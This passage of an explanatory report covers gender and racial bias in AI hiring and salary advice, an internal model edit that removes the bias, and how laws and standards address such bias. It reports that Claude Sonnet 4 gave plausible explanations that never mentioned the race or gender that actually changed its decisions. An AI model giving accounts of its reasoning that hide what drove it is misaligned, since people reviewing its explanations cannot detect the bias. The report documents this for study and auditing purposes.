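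The researchers suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page had caused this, but the gaps remained about as large when they removed that language. The effects of other changes were hard to predict. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before deciding removed the racial gap when the prompt described Meta, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective.

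Salary audits have mostly found higher figures for men, while these hiring tests found a preference for women. A developer who tested only whether women were worse off would have missed the hiring gap. An equivalence test limits the gap in both directions, so it would also catch a fix that overcorrects.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her technical skills from a military career would transfer to the job. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a reader has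 to compare the two to see the problem.

#### Removing the gender signal inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about gender and race that the model computes as it reads. Their method, affine concept editing, works on the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. For gender, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on made-up scenarios about women and men, and average its internal numbers for each group.
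2. Use the difference between the two averages to find the direction that separates the groups.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model handles a new prompt, move its internal numbers to that midpoint at every word and in every layer.

The edit in step 4 is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where v is the list of numbers, u is the direction and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along it. The midpoint is b. If text about women averages 4 on this scale and text about men averages −2, the midpoint is 1. The edit sets every value to 1 along this direction and leaves the rest of v unchanged. Steering, described earlier, instead moved the model's picture of the user towards the gender the user had stated.

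The researchers took the directions from invented scenarios but tested the edit on real résumés, so the result doesn't depend on deriving the directions from similar text. In four open models, the edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually to below 1. It also reduced racial gaps when the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. The researchers did not run a similar test for implicit signs of gender.

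The edit had costs, which varied by model.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions | Candidates accepted with realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The edit probably made Gemma 3 12B more lenient with everyone. The model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, but closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower group's rate adds only 6 points to the average. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, which can't fully explain this model's increase.

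The edit has yet to be tested on salary advice, where a dollar figure can shift by small amounts that a yes-or-no decision would hide. It also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so OpenAI or Anthropic could apply it to its own models, but a company that uses those models through an API could not.

A developer that edited a model to treat everyone as halfway between female and male would have to rerun the whole salary check, using realistic prompts that played no part in designing the edit, and confirm that recommendations still matched market pay. The developer would also have to test questions for which sex is relevant. The edit might equalize salary advice but make advice on cancer screening worse, so the developer might have to apply it only to questions about pay.

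## Do laws and standards require checks of AI advice?

New York City, several US states and the European Union have passed rules on AI in employment, but none clearly requires developers to test a chatbot's advice to the public for gender bias. The rules mostly protect people whom employers use AI to assess, rather than people who ask AI for help. Developers' tests of chatbot advice are therefore largely voluntary.

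### New York City's bias audits

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the world's first law to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates ten business days' notice, according to Thrift's *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real* (2026).

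The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each gender and racial group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool screens 300 men and 200 women and selects 90 of the men (30%) and 48 of the women (24%) for interviews. Men have the higher rate, so their ratio is 1. The ratio for women is 24% / 30% = 0.8.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Many employers use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tool in the example would narrowly avoid that warning.

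#### Why the ratio does not fit salary advice

A chatbot that suggests a salary to a job seeker does not select anyone, so it has no selection rate. For tools that give scores, the city's rules have a second version of the ratio, which compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this version can miss bias because it ignores how far above or below the median people score.

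The same problem would arise with salaries. Suppose a chatbot recommends $110,000 to half of the women and half of the men, $125,000 to the other women, and $150,000 to the other men. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, although the men's average is $12,500 higher. The ratio can also exaggerate a trivial gap. If the chatbot recommended $120,100 to every man and $120,000 to every woman, no woman would be above the median and the ratio for women would be 0.

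Dividing the women's average by the men's would avoid both problems, but the four-fifths rule would then be far too lenient. On a salary of $120,000, it would allow a gap of $24,000. Even the $15,915 gap that Born and colleagues found for Claude would pass if the men's average were more than about $80,000.

The audits also use data on real applicants, so an impact ratio, unlike a test with paired prompts, reflects both the tool's response to gender and other differences between the women and men who applied.

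The law covers hiring and promotion decisions but not pay, so its audits would miss the pay gap reported in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*. The models in that paper were about 14% more likely to hire women, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.87 for men and 1 for women, and both ratios pass the four-fifths rule.

### How well the audits have worked

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance*, student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18.

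These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, may believe its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have been less likely to publish them.

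The law also leaves auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law does not specify whether to test the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same employer. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who developed software for these audits, also identified problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the audits include.

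In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency responsible had found one violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations on its own. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

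Relying on complaints would work even worse for advice, because users rarely see what a chatbot tells other people. A law on advice would need a regulator that runs its own tests. The law could also avoid null compliance by defining which chatbots it covers, for example by number of users, instead of letting companies decide.

### State laws

State laws on AI in employment also focus on employers, and most do not require a bias audit.

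| Rule | Applies from | Who must comply | Is a bias test required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland's law on facial recognition in job interviews | October 2020 | Employers | No, but applicants must consent |
| California's civil rights rules on automated employment decisions | October 2025 | Employers and their agents | No, but testing can count as evidence in a discrimination case |
| Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act | January 2026 | Employers | No, but AI use must not result in discrimination |
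| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Businesses that use AI for significant decisions, such as hiring and pay | No, but they must assess risks |

Unlike New York City's rules, those in Illinois and California also cover pay. An Illinois employer that let a chatbot set starting salaries could break the law if the chatbot offered women less. The Illinois amendment would not apply if a woman used the same chatbot herself and it advised her to ask for less, because the advice would not come from an employer.

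Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect. As first passed, it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential decisions", such as whether to hire someone or grant a loan. Advice to someone seeking the job or loan would be hard to fit into that definition.

### The EU AI Act

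The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, which include recruiting people and making decisions about their terms of work. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and prevent and correct them. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

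A salary coach for job seekers would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the high-risk category covers employers' decisions on pay. But their examples exclude tools that help candidates tailor their CVs or recommend vacancies to them, because the candidate controls the tool and only the candidate sees its suggestions. The same reasoning seems to apply to a tool that suggests what salary to request. The guidelines are a draft and would not bind a court even in their final form.

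Investment advice is not on the list of high-risk uses either. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, and the Commission treats it as exhaustive.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, since the same product can advise a candidate and screen applicants for an employer. The draft guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes them. A provider that lets employers screen applicants with its chatbot might therefore have to check it for bias. However, it could design those checks around hiring and never test the chatbot's advice to applicants.

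#### Rules for the underlying models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendment did not postpone them. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example of these risks, as CDT notes in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

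This is probably the closest the Act comes to requiring a check of advice. Millions of people use the same few models, so a small gap in salary advice could affect many women. But a developer could argue that a gap of 1% or 2% is too small to be a systemic risk, and the Act does not prescribe a test that would settle the question.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code names four risks that developers must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Discrimination is not among the four. Developers are also expected to look for other risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether biased advice is serious enough to assess.

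The 2026 amendment also allows developers of systems that are not high-risk to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not work. Under the amendment, this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". Audits with paired prompts rarely need the permission, because the users in the prompts are invented.

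The EU's Digital Services Act could also apply. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, and to pay for independent audits. A chatbot would have to meet these requirements only if the European Commission designated it as such a service.

### Laws against sex discrimination in services

Older laws ban sex discrimination in services, whether or not the provider uses AI. These laws do not require companies to test in advance, but the risk of losing a lawsuit gives them a reason to.

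The wording of Britain's Equality Act 2010 fits chatbots fairly well. The Act covers services to the public "for payment or not", and a provider can break the law by giving someone a lower-quality service because of her sex. A user could argue that a chatbot gives women a worse service if it advises them to ask for lower salaries than men. The company might reply that a lower request is safer and therefore not worse, so a court would have to decide which advice was better.

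A 2004 EU directive bans sex discrimination in goods and services available to the public but excludes employment, so it would fit investment advice better than salary advice. For salary advice, a user could rely on a 2006 EU directive on employment, which bans discrimination in access to "vocational guidance". It is unclear whether a chatbot provides such guidance when it suggests what salary to ask for.

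Under both directives, a company has to prove that it did not discriminate if a user presents facts that suggest it did. A well-designed audit with paired prompts could supply those facts.

A company would also struggle to defend giving women and men different advice by arguing that the two groups differ on average. In its *Test-Achats* ruling of 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers use accurate statistics to charge women and men different prices. The ruling concerned insurance, but it suggests that accurate averages do not automatically justify treating individuals differently.

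In the United States, the federal law on discrimination in public accommodations does not cover sex. Federal employment law does, but it applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. State laws may fill the gap. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bans sex discrimination by all businesses, though a claimant usually has to show that it was intentional. This would be difficult if a gender difference in an AI's advice came from its training data and nobody at the company intended it.

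Some of the most relevant decisions concern advertising. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court allowed a woman to sue over claims that Facebook had used age and gender to decide who saw insurance advertisements. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements, though its findings are not binding. Both decisions treat automatically selecting what a user sees as possible discrimination, which could help someone challenge a chatbot's advice. But both cases were about withholding information by not showing someone an advertisement. Neither decision settles whether a chatbot discriminates if it gives a woman a worse answer that she is free to reject.

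### Technical standards

NIST's guidance comes closer than these laws to describing a test of advice. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for organizations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. A 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests measuring the quality of service for different groups and testing systems with counterfactual prompts, which are essentially paired prompts. It also recommends standard benchmarks such as BBQ, which are a poor guide to bias in salary advice.

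NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST does not set a maximum gap between groups or check whether anyone follows the guidance. The guidance may also change, since the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published several documents that deal with bias:

- **ISO/IEC TR 24027** (2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it. It is a technical report and contains no requirements.
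- **ISO/IEC TS 12791** (2024) explains how to reduce unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It was not written for open-ended advice, though parts of it could apply to a salary figure.
- **ISO/IEC 42001** (2023) sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, including a process for assessing effects on individuals and groups. A company can pay an outside body to certify that it meets them.

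These documents are voluntary too, unless a law or a contract requires them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a process for managing AI, not that its chatbot gives women and men the same advice.

European standards will carry more legal weight, because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act they cover. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.
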